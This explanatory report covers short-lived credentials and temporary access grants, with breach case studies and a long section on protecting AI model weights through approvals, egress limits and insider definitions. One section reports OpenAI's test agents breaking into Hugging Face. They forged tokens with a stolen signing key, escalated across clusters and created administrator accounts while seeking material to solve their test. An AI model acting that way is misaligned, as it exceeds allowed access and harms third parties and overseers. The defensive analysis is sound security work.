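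An official table that matches a control with an attack technique is thus a prediction that the control will help, even if the technique has been used hundreds of times. An agency can reasonably use the table to choose which controls to try first, but the number of matches doesn't measure how much safer a system is. One match might stand for a control that stops the technique entirely, and another for one that delays it by ten minutes.

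Bodeau and colleagues note that some uses of non-persistence can interfere with monitoring. A company that rebuilds its servers every night removes whatever an intruder left on them, but also the evidence of what the intruder did, unless it first copies the logs elsewhere.

For the "delay" effect, they suggest timing how long a technique takes to succeed with and without the control. Marta's company could do this by hiring testers who start on an engineer's laptop at a random moment and try to reach the customer records. The engineer would have standing rights to the records in one arrangement and two evenly spaced grants a week in the other. The calculation in the previous section predicts an average delay of 1.75 days, with individual waits from zero to 3.5 days. A dozen runs should give an average within about 0.6 days of that figure. If the testers regularly get through in an hour, they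 have found a route that the grants do not cover, which is more useful for the company to know than the average.

A test like this would measure the control as the company actually runs it. But testers with two weeks cannot imitate a spy who is willing to stay for months, and one company's result may not apply to another with different software.

### Comparing organizations

The statistics from Verizon and Kutscher can't directly show whether these practices have limited credential theft and lateral movement, because they only cover breaches that happened. If an expired token stops an intruder, no data is lost and nobody calls an investigator, so the statistics don't include the attempt. To estimate the effect, a researcher would have to compare how common temporary access is among breached organizations and among similar ones that weren't breached.

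The number of breaches would be large enough to show whether just-in-time access reduces risk, even though few organizations have fully adopted it. Suppose the share is 1%, as CyberArk found in its survey. Of 22,000 breaches, about 220 should have hit those organizations if the practice made no difference, and about 110 if it halved the risk. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The published breach figures don't include how each victim managed its privileged access, but insurers and investigators would be well placed to collect that information.

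Even with that information, the comparison could mislead, because an organization that has removed all its standing privileges has probably also patched its servers, trained its help desk and hired good security staff. It might have half as many breaches as others for those reasons alone. Comparing teams within one organization would be fairer, particularly if the organization removed their standing privileges in a random order and counted intrusions throughout. But serious intrusions into a single organization are rare, so it would have to count smaller events, such as attempts to use an expired credential or a right that was no longer active.

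Companies that run very large services see enough attacks to produce better evidence. Google's use of a comparison group for Chrome on the Mac is the right way to settle part of the question, although the result would apply to browser sessions, not to administrators' rights.

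## How do intruders succeed where credentials are short-lived?

Several investigations of individual breaches describe intruders who got around expiry by controlling something that could produce new tokens, such as an engineer's computer or the issuer's signing key, so they rarely needed any one token to last.

### A stolen session at CircleCI

CircleCI runs automated jobs that test and release its customers' software, and for this it stores their keys and tokens for other services, such as GitHub and AWS. CircleCI (2023) reports that malicious software infected an engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022 and stole the cookie for a single sign-on session, a login that opens many of a company's systems. With the cookie, the thief needed no second proof of identity.

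The engineer's regular duties included creating access tokens for production systems, so whoever had the session could create them too. The intruder explored the systems on 19 December and copied customers' data on 22 December, including their stored keys and tokens. CircleCI had encrypted the data, but the intruder also took the encryption keys from a running program.

CircleCI doesn't say how long the session or the production tokens were valid. If sessions had lasted eight hours, one stolen on 16 December would have been useless by the 19th. But CircleCI's antivirus software had not detected the malicious program, which could presumably have copied the engineer's next session. Fifteen-minute production tokens would not have stopped the intruder either, who could have created a new one whenever the last expired.

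Expiry would have done much more to protect the customers' stored credentials. Thirteen days passed between the theft and CircleCI's warning on 4 January 2023. A permanent AWS key in CircleCI's store worked throughout unless its owner happened to replace it, while a 15-minute credential would have expired on the day of the theft. CircleCI now advises customers to use OpenID Connect (OIDC) tokens wherever possible. OIDC is a standard that lets a job prove its identity to a cloud provider and receive a temporary credential, so the customer has no permanent key to store. When CircleCI published its account, fewer than five customers had reported unauthorized access to their other systems, though the company could not check this itself.

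### Protecting the engineer's laptop and session

A company can make such a theft harder by restricting what runs on laptops with access to production. The files that CircleCI told customers to search for include PTX-Player, packaged the way Mac applications usually are, so the malware may have looked like an ordinary application. A laptop that runs only approved programs would probably have blocked it. Engineers dislike this restriction because they often need to try new software, so a company may need to give them a second computer just for production work.

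CircleCI added authentication steps for employees who kept production access, intended to stop even someone with a stolen session. The company doesn't say what the steps are. A strong version could require the engineer to touch a USB security key every time they create a production token, which would stop a remote thief who had the session but lacked the key. As with PIM, each request would need a new check, and an intruder on the engineer's own laptop could still wait for the engineer to touch the key.

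Two-party authorization would have required the intruder to deceive a second person or take over a second laptop. CircleCI doesn't list it among its changes. Requiring a second person's approval for a task that engineers perform regularly would encourage the careless approval described earlier, but CircleCI could have limited that problem by requiring approval only for tokens that give access to customers' secrets.

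On 4 January, CircleCI cut off production access for nearly all employees, and it later limited access to very few. It also planned to make permissions "more ephemeral", to make tokens stolen in a similar attack less useful. If this includes the right to create production tokens, a stolen session would be much less useful to an intruder when its owner had no active grant.

### Microsoft's signing key from 2016

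CircleCI's intruder still depended on the company's systems to issue each token. An intruder with a signing key can create tokens on his own computer. He chooses the user's name and the expiry date, signs the token, and any service that trusts the key accepts it. A 15-minute limit on tokens hardly affects him, because he can make a new one whenever the last one expires.

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used forged tokens to read email at 22 organizations and in more than 500 personal accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel that examined major cyber incidents, published the most detailed account, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which describes the group as a Chinese espionage operation. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group had access to some mailboxes for at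 least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and intended to retire it in March 2021. Its staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and not often. In 2021 they stopped entirely after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. Microsoft had automated key replacement for business accounts but not yet for consumer accounts, and it had no automatic alert for aging keys. Its services therefore still accepted the 2016 key in 2023.

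The key should at least have been limited to consumer mailboxes. But Microsoft published its consumer and business keys in a common list, and it had not properly updated the software that services used to tell them apart. As a result, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, accepted business-account tokens signed with a consumer key, and Storm-0558 could open essentially any mailbox on the service.

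Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, and by the end of the Board's review it still didn't know. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, that a file saved after a system crash had contained the key. It later told the Board that it had found no such file, but didn't correct the public account until March 2024.

Microsoft also suspects a connection with an earlier intrusion. Between April and August 2021, Storm-0558 had access to the company's corporate network through an engineer's account, using an authentication token captured from a compromised device. If the group obtained the signing key during that intrusion, one stolen token eventually let it create any number of new ones, but Microsoft has no direct evidence that the key was taken then.

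### Replacing and isolating signing keys

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys by hand, finished automating the process, or set up an alert for old keys. The Board recommends replacing keys automatically and often, for example every month. If Storm-0558 did take the key by August 2021, monthly replacement would have made it useless more than a year and a half before the attacks on Exchange Online. But an intruder who can still reach the place where a company keeps its keys can take the next one too.

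The lifetime of ordinary tokens affects how quickly a company can retire a signing key. When Microsoft introduces a new key, its users still have genuine tokens with the old key's signature. Services must accept the old key until the last of those tokens expires, or some users will have to log in again. If the issuer uses each key for K days and its tokens last L days, a stolen key works for at most

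K + L days.

If an issuer signs tokens with a key for 30 days, systems must keep trusting that key until the last of those tokens expires. A thief can therefore use a stolen key for at most 30 days and one hour if tokens last one hour, or 120 days if they last 90 days. Short-lived tokens limit the damage from a stolen signing key indirectly, by letting the issuer retire the key sooner.

A hardware security module keeps an issuer's signing key from being copied, as a security chip does for the private key on a laptop. An intruder who takes over the issuer can still send the module tokens to sign, but he can't copy the key and use it elsewhere for years. Once the company removes him from the issuer, he has only the tokens he has already made. The Board recommends isolated key storage, using such modules where feasible, but accepts that traditional modules may not be viable for systems of every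 size.

The Board also wants cloud providers to log all access to signing keys and to keep those logs for at least two years after a key expires. Microsoft lacked the records to determine how or when Storm-0558 had stolen its key. A company without such records can replace a stolen key but cannot be sure that it has closed the route the thief used.

### Limiting what a signature can open

A service can reject signatures from keys not meant for it. If Exchange Online had done this, the intruders could not have used the stolen key against the 22 organizations, though they could still have used it against the personal accounts. A cloud provider can go further and give each customer a separate key. According to the Board, Oracle requires this of its cloud customers, so the theft of one customer's key doesn't expose the others.

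Services can also check whether the issuer created a token. Google redesigned its login system to record each token in a database where it can, and to check tokens against those records. A forged token has no record, so Google can reject it even if its signature is valid. This is the live check described earlier, and it depends on a central system. The Board notes that outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins cannot use it. At least one major provider already uses each practice that the Board recommends, so the practices are technically feasible. It is less clear whether a smaller company could afford all of them.

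Token binding would not have prevented the forgeries, because a thief with the signing key can bind a token to his own private key. But it might have shortened the investigation by letting investigators rule out the theft of tokens from victims' devices sooner. Microsoft's early advice led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to suspect that kind of theft, and the centre spent two days collecting as many of the devices as it could.

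### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and used a stolen signing key and machines that could request tokens. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by autonomous software but did not identify who was running it. The agents belonged to ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking abilities. According to an OpenAI technical report, the agents were looking for material that would help them solve the test.

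OpenAI's report describes what the main credentials opened.

| Credential | Reported lifetime | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 users' tokens, found in a public dataset | Not stated | Write access to Hugging Face's platform |
| Credentials of a machine that processed datasets | Temporary | Information about that machine and one of its workloads |
| Secret for a tool that manages access to clusters | Not stated | A list of about 54 destinations, and an administrator's read-only view of one cluster |
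| Key to the company's private network | Not stated, but still usable after almost 27 hours | Internal source code |
| Material for signing tokens | Not stated | Forged tokens that a storage service accepted |

(A cluster is a group of machines that a company manages together.)

The 14 users' tokens were already public, so the agents didn't need to break in to get them. OpenAI doesn't say how long the tokens had been exposed. Agents in an unrelated OpenAI project had found six other exposed Hugging Face tokens in May. Ordinary expiry dates could have invalidated many such tokens before any agent found them.

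Short-lived credentials gave less protection once the agents controlled a machine inside Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), explains that the agents used a machine's own credentials to request fresh tokens for the programs running on it. Such machines request tokens as part of their normal work, so there was no obvious reason to refuse. The agents then found a signing key among a cluster's stored secrets and began making short-lived tokens themselves. According to OpenAI, they used one forged token to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account.

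The agents went from running code on one machine to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. An intruder using 15-minute tokens would need 52 of them to cover 13 hours. A person might make a mistake or fall asleep, but a program can easily fetch a new token every 15 minutes. The agents also passed credentials to one another. Credentials from Hugging Face's production systems were available to the other agents about 26 minutes after one agent first got a production machine to disclose its settings.

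### Where narrow rights and expiry could slow the agents

One agent used a machine's temporary credentials to read information about that machine. The cluster refused its requests for wider listings and for the cluster's stored secrets because the credentials, though still valid, did not carry the necessary rights. Their short lifetime played no part in the refusal. Other agents still obtained stored secrets with different credentials.

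The private network key is the strongest argument for expiring credentials inside Hugging Face. Agents extracted it at 20:18 UTC on 11 July and used it to connect a machine to the network at 22:59 the next day. An eight-hour key would have expired by then. The agents might have stolen a replacement, since they were still collecting secrets from Hugging Face's machines on the afternoon of 12 July, but stealing it would have given the company another chance to notice them.

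The agents obtained far more access than they used, including production database credentials, tokens for the company's messaging system and dozens of keys for outside services. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account in which the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. They also downloaded four private code repositories. The loss of customer content was probably limited more by what the agents were looking for than by their credentials. A criminal group with the same access might have copied much more.

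### A forged credential instead of an implant

The agents also stole the signing key for an internal OpenAI server that stores software packages, and on 13 July they used it to forge an administrator's token. Six days later, agents in a separate test found the key material and the code for forging tokens, which the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server. The second group made a new administrator's token, and the server accepted it.

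OpenAI observes that the agents did not need a persistent implant, a malicious program that stays on a machine to keep access open, because they could create fresh administrator credentials. A defender who searches only for such programs could declare the server clean while the intruder is still able to return. Reinstalling the server wouldn't help either if staff then restored the old signing key. After an intruder steals a signing key, the company has to replace it and delete any accounts created with the forged credentials. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made.

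An issuer can also grant tokens that last too long without any forgery. On 9 July the same server issued agents year-long access tokens. A company that relies on short lifetimes should set a maximum at the issuer and, where possible, have its services reject any token that exceeds it. These limits would prevent mistakes like the year-long tokens, although a thief with the signing key could still make a series of short-lived ones.

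Hugging Face revoked and replaced the credentials it knew to be affected and began replacing secrets more broadly as a precaution. It recommended that users replace their tokens too. When OpenAI contacted it on 20 July about credentials found among the agents' files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face doesn't specify in its disclosure whether it replaced the signing key, which matters more than any single token. The intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since announced alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, along with stricter controls on what its clusters will run.

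OpenAI removed a shared credential from new research jobs on 5 and 6 July, after agents took over the package server for the first time. Its later plan focuses on isolating research machines, monitoring models' behavior, training the models differently and responding faster. Neither this plan nor Hugging Face's disclosure mentions shorter credential lifetimes. These priorities are reasonable for this kind of intruder, although expiry dates on users' tokens would take little effort to add.

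### When it pays to have one secret instead of many

When credentials are short-lived, the issuer holds the lasting secret, but an intruder can still use a user's computer to get new credentials. Before Marta's company adopted certificates, each of its 30 administrators had a permanent private key. The company now has one signing key and 30 laptops that can each obtain a day's access.

Whether this is a gain depends on how well the company protects the signing key. Suppose that each permanent key has a 2% chance of leaking in a year, and that losing the signing key would be as bad as losing all 30. The expected yearly loss from permanent keys, measured in single keys, is 30 × 2% = 0.6. If p is the yearly chance that someone steals the signing key, the expected loss from that is 30p. The two are equal when p is also 2%. The number of administrators cancels out, so in this simple model the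 company gains whenever its signing key is less likely to be stolen than an average administrator's key. (The model ignores the few hours of access that a leaked certificate still gives.)

Most companies should be able to meet that condition. Nobody has to carry the signing key on a laptop, and a company can more easily afford special hardware for one key than for every key. But intruders also try much harder to steal the signing key. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Google linked Storm-0558 to the group behind a series of intrusions in 2009, and that this group had looked for where companies manage the keys to their login systems. A stolen signing key may also do more than 30 times as much harm, because the thief can pick the most valuable accounts instead of settling for whichever key leaked. Larger organizations have a greater need for separate signing keys for separate groups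 of users.

An intruder on one of the laptops can keep getting new certificates only until someone cleans the machine. CircleCI's intruder got around this limit by using temporary access to copy customers' permanent keys. A company that shortens the life of its administrators' credentials but keeps a store of permanent ones is vulnerable to the same attack.

A single signing key also makes it easier to cut an intruder off, if the company discovers the theft. CircleCI took just over a week to replace its customers' GitHub tokens. Microsoft could invalidate all of Storm-0558's forged tokens by revoking one key and clearing stored data that depended on it. The group almost immediately began trying to regain access through phishing.

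## How should engineers who need model weights get access to them?

An AI laboratory cannot disable stolen model weights the way Microsoft could disable Storm-0558's forged tokens, by revoking one key. The weights are large files, and a thief with a copy can run the model on his own machines, beyond the reach of the developer's monitoring and safeguards, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

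For model weights, unlike most systems, a temporary grant must also limit what an engineer, or an intruder using her account, can copy out before it expires.

### Which jobs need the files

Customers of most commercial AI models have no access to the weights. They can use the models only through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) calls such models closed. A laboratory can give most of its own staff similar access. A researcher testing whether a model gives dangerous answers needs to send it questions and read the replies, which she can do without being able to copy the model.

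| Job | What the engineer needs |
|---|---|
| Testing answers or building a product | An interface that runs the model |
| Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) | An interface that accepts the examples and keeps the resulting weights |
| Studying the model's internal calculations | Often an interface that returns selected intermediate values, sometimes the weights |
| Moving a checkpoint to another data center | A command that copies the files, without permission to read them |
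| Repairing a server that fails to run the model | Usually logs and a substitute model, occasionally the machine that holds the real weights |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, often from partway through training. An engineer doesn't need full access to move one. She only has to name the checkpoint and the destination, and a program can do the copying, much as Google's Tool Proxy runs commands on Google's servers for engineers. If the files stay encrypted on the way and only the destination's machines can get the key, she never handles a usable copy.

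Repairs are harder. When a server runs out of memory or responds too slowly, an engineer can often reproduce the fault using a model of the same size with random weights. This does not work when the fault depends on the real weights, for example when a model gives worse answers after conversion to a more compact format. Someone may then need full control of a machine with the real weights in its memory, and full control generally includes the ability to copy them. Some research has the same problem, because a scientist trying a new way to alter a model cannot always say beforehand which weights she will want to read or change.

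Interfaces can also fall into the wrong hands, but the loss is smaller. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access that the company had given a contractor. Anthropic can close an account that someone is misusing to run a model. It could not have done anything comparable about a copy of the weights. (Interfaces do give away something lasting, since a user can save a model's answers and train another model to imitate them.)

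### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they do

Both companies describe just-in-time grants with two-party authorization. These descriptions are self-reported and omit most of the settings that determine how well such grants work.

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended that nobody have persistent access to "production-critical environments". An engineer would have to ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic wanted this for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models, and argued that even small laboratories could manage it. Anthropic was still introducing the controls itself at the time.

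By May 2025, the company reported that it had automated the procedure for granting access to model weights. An employee who needs access must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second party's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. These steps resemble the strictest settings of Microsoft's PIM, where approval and fresh authentication are optional.

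The report presents this as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections that Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 included more than 100 new security controls, one of which lets only approved programs run on employees' computers.

In 2026, Anthropic reported in its first Risk Report under a new policy that privileged cloud accounts must authenticate again every hour and that only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights. Anthropic also rejects requests from outside approved networks to operate on sensitive resources, even if the credentials are valid, so a thief cannot use a stolen token from his own machines. This gives some of the protection of binding a token to a device, but it does not stop an intruder who operates from inside an approved network.

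OpenAI runs its research computers on Microsoft's cloud and handles access requests through an internal service called AccessManager. According to OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), access to storage that holds model weights requires approval from more than one person, and grants for sensitive resources expire after a set period unless someone renews them. OpenAI doesn't say how long that period is or what renewal requires. If renewal took only one click, an engineer could keep extending short grants and have something close to standing access.

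AccessManager also uses GPT-4, one of OpenAI's own models, to make grants narrower. When an employee searches for a resource, GPT-4 suggests specific roles that give access to it, so that she doesn't request a broad one. People check the suggestion when she makes the request, and again at the approval stage if the role requires approval. This is a sensible use of a model that sometimes makes mistakes, because a wrong suggestion doesn't grant access by itself.

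OpenAI introduces its protections for weights with the words "may include", so its account doesn't establish that all of them are in use. It also says that exceptions are sometimes vital if other controls make up for them. The account concerns the research environment, where the company trains unreleased models, rather than the servers that handle customer requests. Anthropic also had exceptions, and in 2025 it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" as unfinished work. Neither company says how many exceptions it had, how many people could request access to weights, or how often approvers refused.

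Anthropic says outside auditors reviewed an early design of its ASL-3 controls and made important suggestions, and OpenAI says a security consultancy tried to break into its research environment. Neither account includes the findings.

### What the companies have published since

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy listed the controls that ASL-3 required. Anthropic came to see the lists as too rigid, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 24 February, relies instead on Risk Reports and a public roadmap. The change lets engineers replace a control with a better one, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to say that the company has broken a promise.

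The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. He is writing about model releases, but the objection applies equally to a company's account of its own security. Anthropic partly answered it in April 2026 by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, the authority to request external review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

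The roadmap of 19 October 2026 has two goals that relate to access. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behavior by insiders, whether people or AI systems. By July 2027, it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements, which now include the physical security of data centers because the company is building its own. Anthropic has redacted parts of the public version to avoid helping attackers.

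OpenAI has been raising its standards since its agents broke into Hugging Face. Immediately after the break-in, it paused some uses of its frontier models in its research clusters, including runs in which a model could execute code. It says the new standards have brought great cost and delays to frontier research. This is at least some evidence that the restrictions are real, because a control that nobody notices often isn't being applied.

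### A copy outlasts the grant

When a grant expires, the engineer can no longer open the files, but any copy she has made remains. A short grant therefore protects the weights only if copying them takes longer than the grant lasts, and on a modern network it usually doesn't.

Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB), and a grant lasts two hours, which is 7,200 seconds. A network link of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 GB per second, so during the grant it could carry

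1.25 GB × 7,200 = 9,000 GB, or 9 TB.

A two-hour grant is long enough to copy the model nine times. The first copy would be complete after 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes, so even a newly issued 15-minute token would last long enough. Cutting the grant to one hour would make no difference to a prepared thief.

Now suppose that the laboratory lets only 10 megabytes (MB) per second leave. In two hours, the thief could take

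10 MB × 7,200 = 72,000 MB, or 72 GB,

which is 7.2% of the weights. A full copy would take 100,000 seconds, or nearly 28 hours. Most models are useless with more than nine tenths of their weights missing, so here the combination of a short grant and a slow exit does protect the model, although neither would be enough alone.

The protection is weaker than 7.2% suggests. An engineer with a two-hour grant twice a week could take the whole model in 14 grants, or seven weeks, unless somebody tracks the total data sent out. A thief who can copy the files to another machine inside the laboratory during the first 13 minutes could also send them out over the following 28 hours, even after the grant expires. To prevent this, the laboratory would also have to stop people from copying weights to other machines inside the building. Anthropic says it restricts where anyone can store weights in its cloud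 systems, which addresses part of this problem.

### How low an outbound limit has to be

Anthropic calls its restrictions on outgoing data "egress bandwidth controls". It regards them as more experimental than the rest of its program, and in 2025 it described them as preliminary. The controls rely on the large size of model weights. Passwords and customer records are small enough to send over almost any connection, but Anthropic expects that limits will eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to get the weights out before someone notices. Unusual traffic can also trigger an alert, and security systems can then block it. Anthropic adds that it had to find out how data was leaving its systems as part of the project.

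The company has not published its limits. How low they need to be depends on how quickly it would discover a thief. If the weights have size S and the defender takes time D to notice, the rate must stay below

S/D.

For 1 TB and a delay of one day, the limit would be about 11.6 MB per second. A delay of 14 days, the median in Mandiant's investigations, would require a limit of about 0.8 MB per second, and the 122-day median in espionage cases would require about 0.1 MB per second. Half of the intruders in each group stay longer than the median, so even these limits are too high. Watching outgoing traffic closely should cut a laboratory's delay to well under 14 days, and is probably an easier way to gain safety than lowering the limit further.

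The share of the weights an intruder could copy also depends on the model's size. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", and the two-hour grant at 10 MB per second would release only 2.4% of a 3 TB model. But engineers often store weights with fewer digits per number to save memory, and such a version can be a quarter of the original size and still work well. A defender should therefore base the calculation on the smallest copy worth stealing.

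The limit also has to cover the whole environment. If 100 machines could each send 10 MB per second, they could together send 1 TB in under 17 minutes. A laboratory can set a far lower limit on the machines where its engineers handle weights than on those that serve the public, because the latter have to send data to customers all day. Suppose a service holds 100,000 conversations at once and sends 200 bytes of text per second in each. Its normal traffic would be 20 MB per second, enough to send 1 TB in about 14 hours.

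OpenAI's published approach restricts where data can be sent, not how much. Its research environment blocks all outgoing connections except those to listed addresses. This prevents the simplest theft, sending the files to a rented server, but an approved address that accepts uploads could still receive them. Destination lists and volume limits make up for each other's weaknesses, so a laboratory should have both. Neither is easy to keep strict when researchers constantly want new software and data.

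### Insiders who can request access

Limits on outgoing data apply to dishonest employees as well as outside intruders, but an employee may know what the limits are and who approves requests. Anthropic's policy has distinguished two kinds of insider since version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025. A "basic" insider has no persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights, while a "sophisticated" insider has persistent access or can request time-limited access. ASL-3, which the company first activated in the same month, is meant to withstand only basic insiders.

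The word "sophisticated" is a little misleading, because the definition does not depend on skill. Every eligible user counts as sophisticated, whether she holds access permanently or has never activated her right to it. Removing standing privileges may well reduce the danger from these people, but Anthropic still does not promise to be protected against any of them.

Two-party authorization should still help a good deal if approvers pay attention. Suppose that 50 people can request access and approve each other's requests, and that each has an independent 0.1% chance each year of turning dishonest or losing control of their account. The chance that this happens to at least one of them is about 4.9%, but a theft would now require at least two, and the chance of that is about 0.12%. With only ten eligible people, the two figures fall to 1% and 0.0045%, so reducing the number of eligible people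 lowers the risk by a larger factor when a theft requires two of them.

If honest approvers carelessly accept nine in ten bad requests, the yearly chance of a theft among the 50 goes back up to about 4.4%. These numbers optimistically assume that the requester and approver are compromised independently. The same malware could take over both laptops, and a state that recruits one employee can try to recruit her friend.

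### Do a cloud provider's staff count as insiders?

Laboratories often keep their weights on other companies' computers, and the staff there do not ask the laboratory's approvers for anything. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made this the basis of a public charge against Anthropic. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* appeared on the day that Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia. (RSP stands for the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.)

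His argument has four steps:

1. Version 2.2 promises strong protection against most attackers, and it lists corporate espionage teams among them.
2. Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft in many regions, so copies of the weights are probably in many of those companies' data centers.
3. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's own team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
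4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without too much difficulty.

Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking the promises in its policy, but he did not think the company was being especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments and had made no exceptions for cloud providers. He said he could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton pointed in a later message to the May 2025 update, which excluded sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said outright that the threat was out of scope. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorized access, which he thought matched a US government definition. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners or that their executives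 would approve such a plan.

Habryka thought this stretched the word "insider" too far. He took it to mean an employee of Anthropic or at most a contractor. He estimated that the broad reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he didn't believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to weights. But the policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights", and a technician can have access to a machine without permission to read what is on it.

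When questioned further, Karnofsky said that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and that he wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently. He thought the policy's scope did include partners' employees who could reach the machines but lacked that authorization. His impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them, though he did not know all the details. The remaining disagreement was technical. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designed its servers so that none of its staff can read customers' data, and that outside testers had found no gaps in the design. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

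Habryka has the stronger argument about the wording. The definitions of basic and sophisticated insiders appear in a note attached to the words "internal employees", which would not normally include Amazon's staff. Nobody in the exchange produced evidence that settles whether those staff could take the weights. Habryka himself estimated only about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

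Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. In its account of weight security, the 2026 Risk Report keeps nearly the same definition and does not specify whether an insider can work for another company.

A laboratory can't solve this with its own access grants, because the provider decides who may enter the building and maintain the machines. It needs confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while a computer is working on them, so that the computer's operator cannot read them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists a study of whether the company could use confidential computing throughout research and development among its candidate projects for early 2026. If a laboratory builds its own data centers, as Anthropic is now doing, it no longer has to guard against the provider's executives, but it must vet and watch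 the technicians itself.

### Security levels and state attackers

In 2024, RAND, a US research organization, published a scale of security levels for model weights that many people use to compare laboratories. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly Security Level 3 (SL3), which is meant to disrupt cybercrime syndicates and insider threats but not attackers with greater resources, such as states.

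That comparison looks slightly generous to Anthropic. ASL-3 and SL3 both cover criminal groups. But according to a passage that a commenter quoted during the dispute over insiders, a key goal of SL3 is also to reduce the risk from insiders such as company employees, and Anthropic excludes the employees best placed to take the weights from ASL-3. Anthropic could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3 on this point, which the similar names make easy to miss.

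Anthropic also doesn't aim to stop states that target it specifically, or about ten other groups with comparable resources. In 2025 it reasoned that the models of the time would not make such attackers much more dangerous. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) reserved protection against states for a higher level, ASL-4, the minimum it would require for models that could dramatically speed up AI development. In the 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says that defending against state attackers with novel methods would take more investment in security than it has made so far.

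In its roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate or greatly accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams as soon as early 2027. Its main program of security improvements is not due until July of that year. Temporary grants will do little to protect the weights from a state in the meantime, since a state can wait for a grant, recruit an approver or attack the issuer.

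An isolated network would do more. If the machines that hold the weights have no connection to the outside, the outbound limit is zero and a thief has to carry the files out physically. In May 2026 Anthropic was skeptical that this was feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much such extreme security would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments in the near future. It had not put the same effort into testing the physical security that isolation depends on. A model with customers can't be completely isolated, because they need a way to send questions and receive answers, but a narrow route for text is much easier to monitor than a research cluster's general-purpose connections.

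### A specimen policy

The following example policy uses invented figures for a laboratory with 1 TB of model weights. It applies to people, not to programs.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Normal work | Nobody has a standing right to read weights. Staff run, fine-tune and study models through interfaces. |
| Eligible users | Ten named engineers. Eligibility lapses after 90 days unless a manager renews it. |
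| Request | The engineer names the checkpoint, the machine and a repair ticket. Software confirms that the ticket exists and is assigned to her. |
| Approval | A colleague from another team reads the request and approves it with her own hardware key. |
| Duration | One hour. The system then closes open sessions, and an extension needs a new approval. |
| Place of work | A managed workstation, connected to an isolated environment from which she can view results but not download files. |
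| Outbound limit | 10 MB per second and 20 GB per week for the whole environment, with an alarm at 5 GB in a day. |
| Review | The security team examines every session within two working days and submits one deliberately bad request a month. |
| Break-glass access | Two people can restart or replace machines without normal approval. The outbound limits stay in force. |

The weekly cap provides most of the protection. At 20 GB a week, a full copy of the weights would take 50 weeks, and a version compressed to a quarter of the size would take more than 12. With only the speed limit, a full copy would take 28 hours. The deliberately bad requests are an easy way to test how often the second person refuses, which affects how useful her approval is. If approvers accept most of these requests, the two-party rule adds little security.

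The cap would also block legitimate work, since moving one checkpoint to another data center would use up 50 weeks of the allowance. Such transfers need a separate service that accepts only a checkpoint's name and a destination from an approved list, and sends the files encrypted. Adding a destination should require at least two approvers and a waiting period of about a day, because whoever controls the list can send the whole model anywhere in 13 minutes.

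## What about servers, automated jobs and AI agents that need access all the time?

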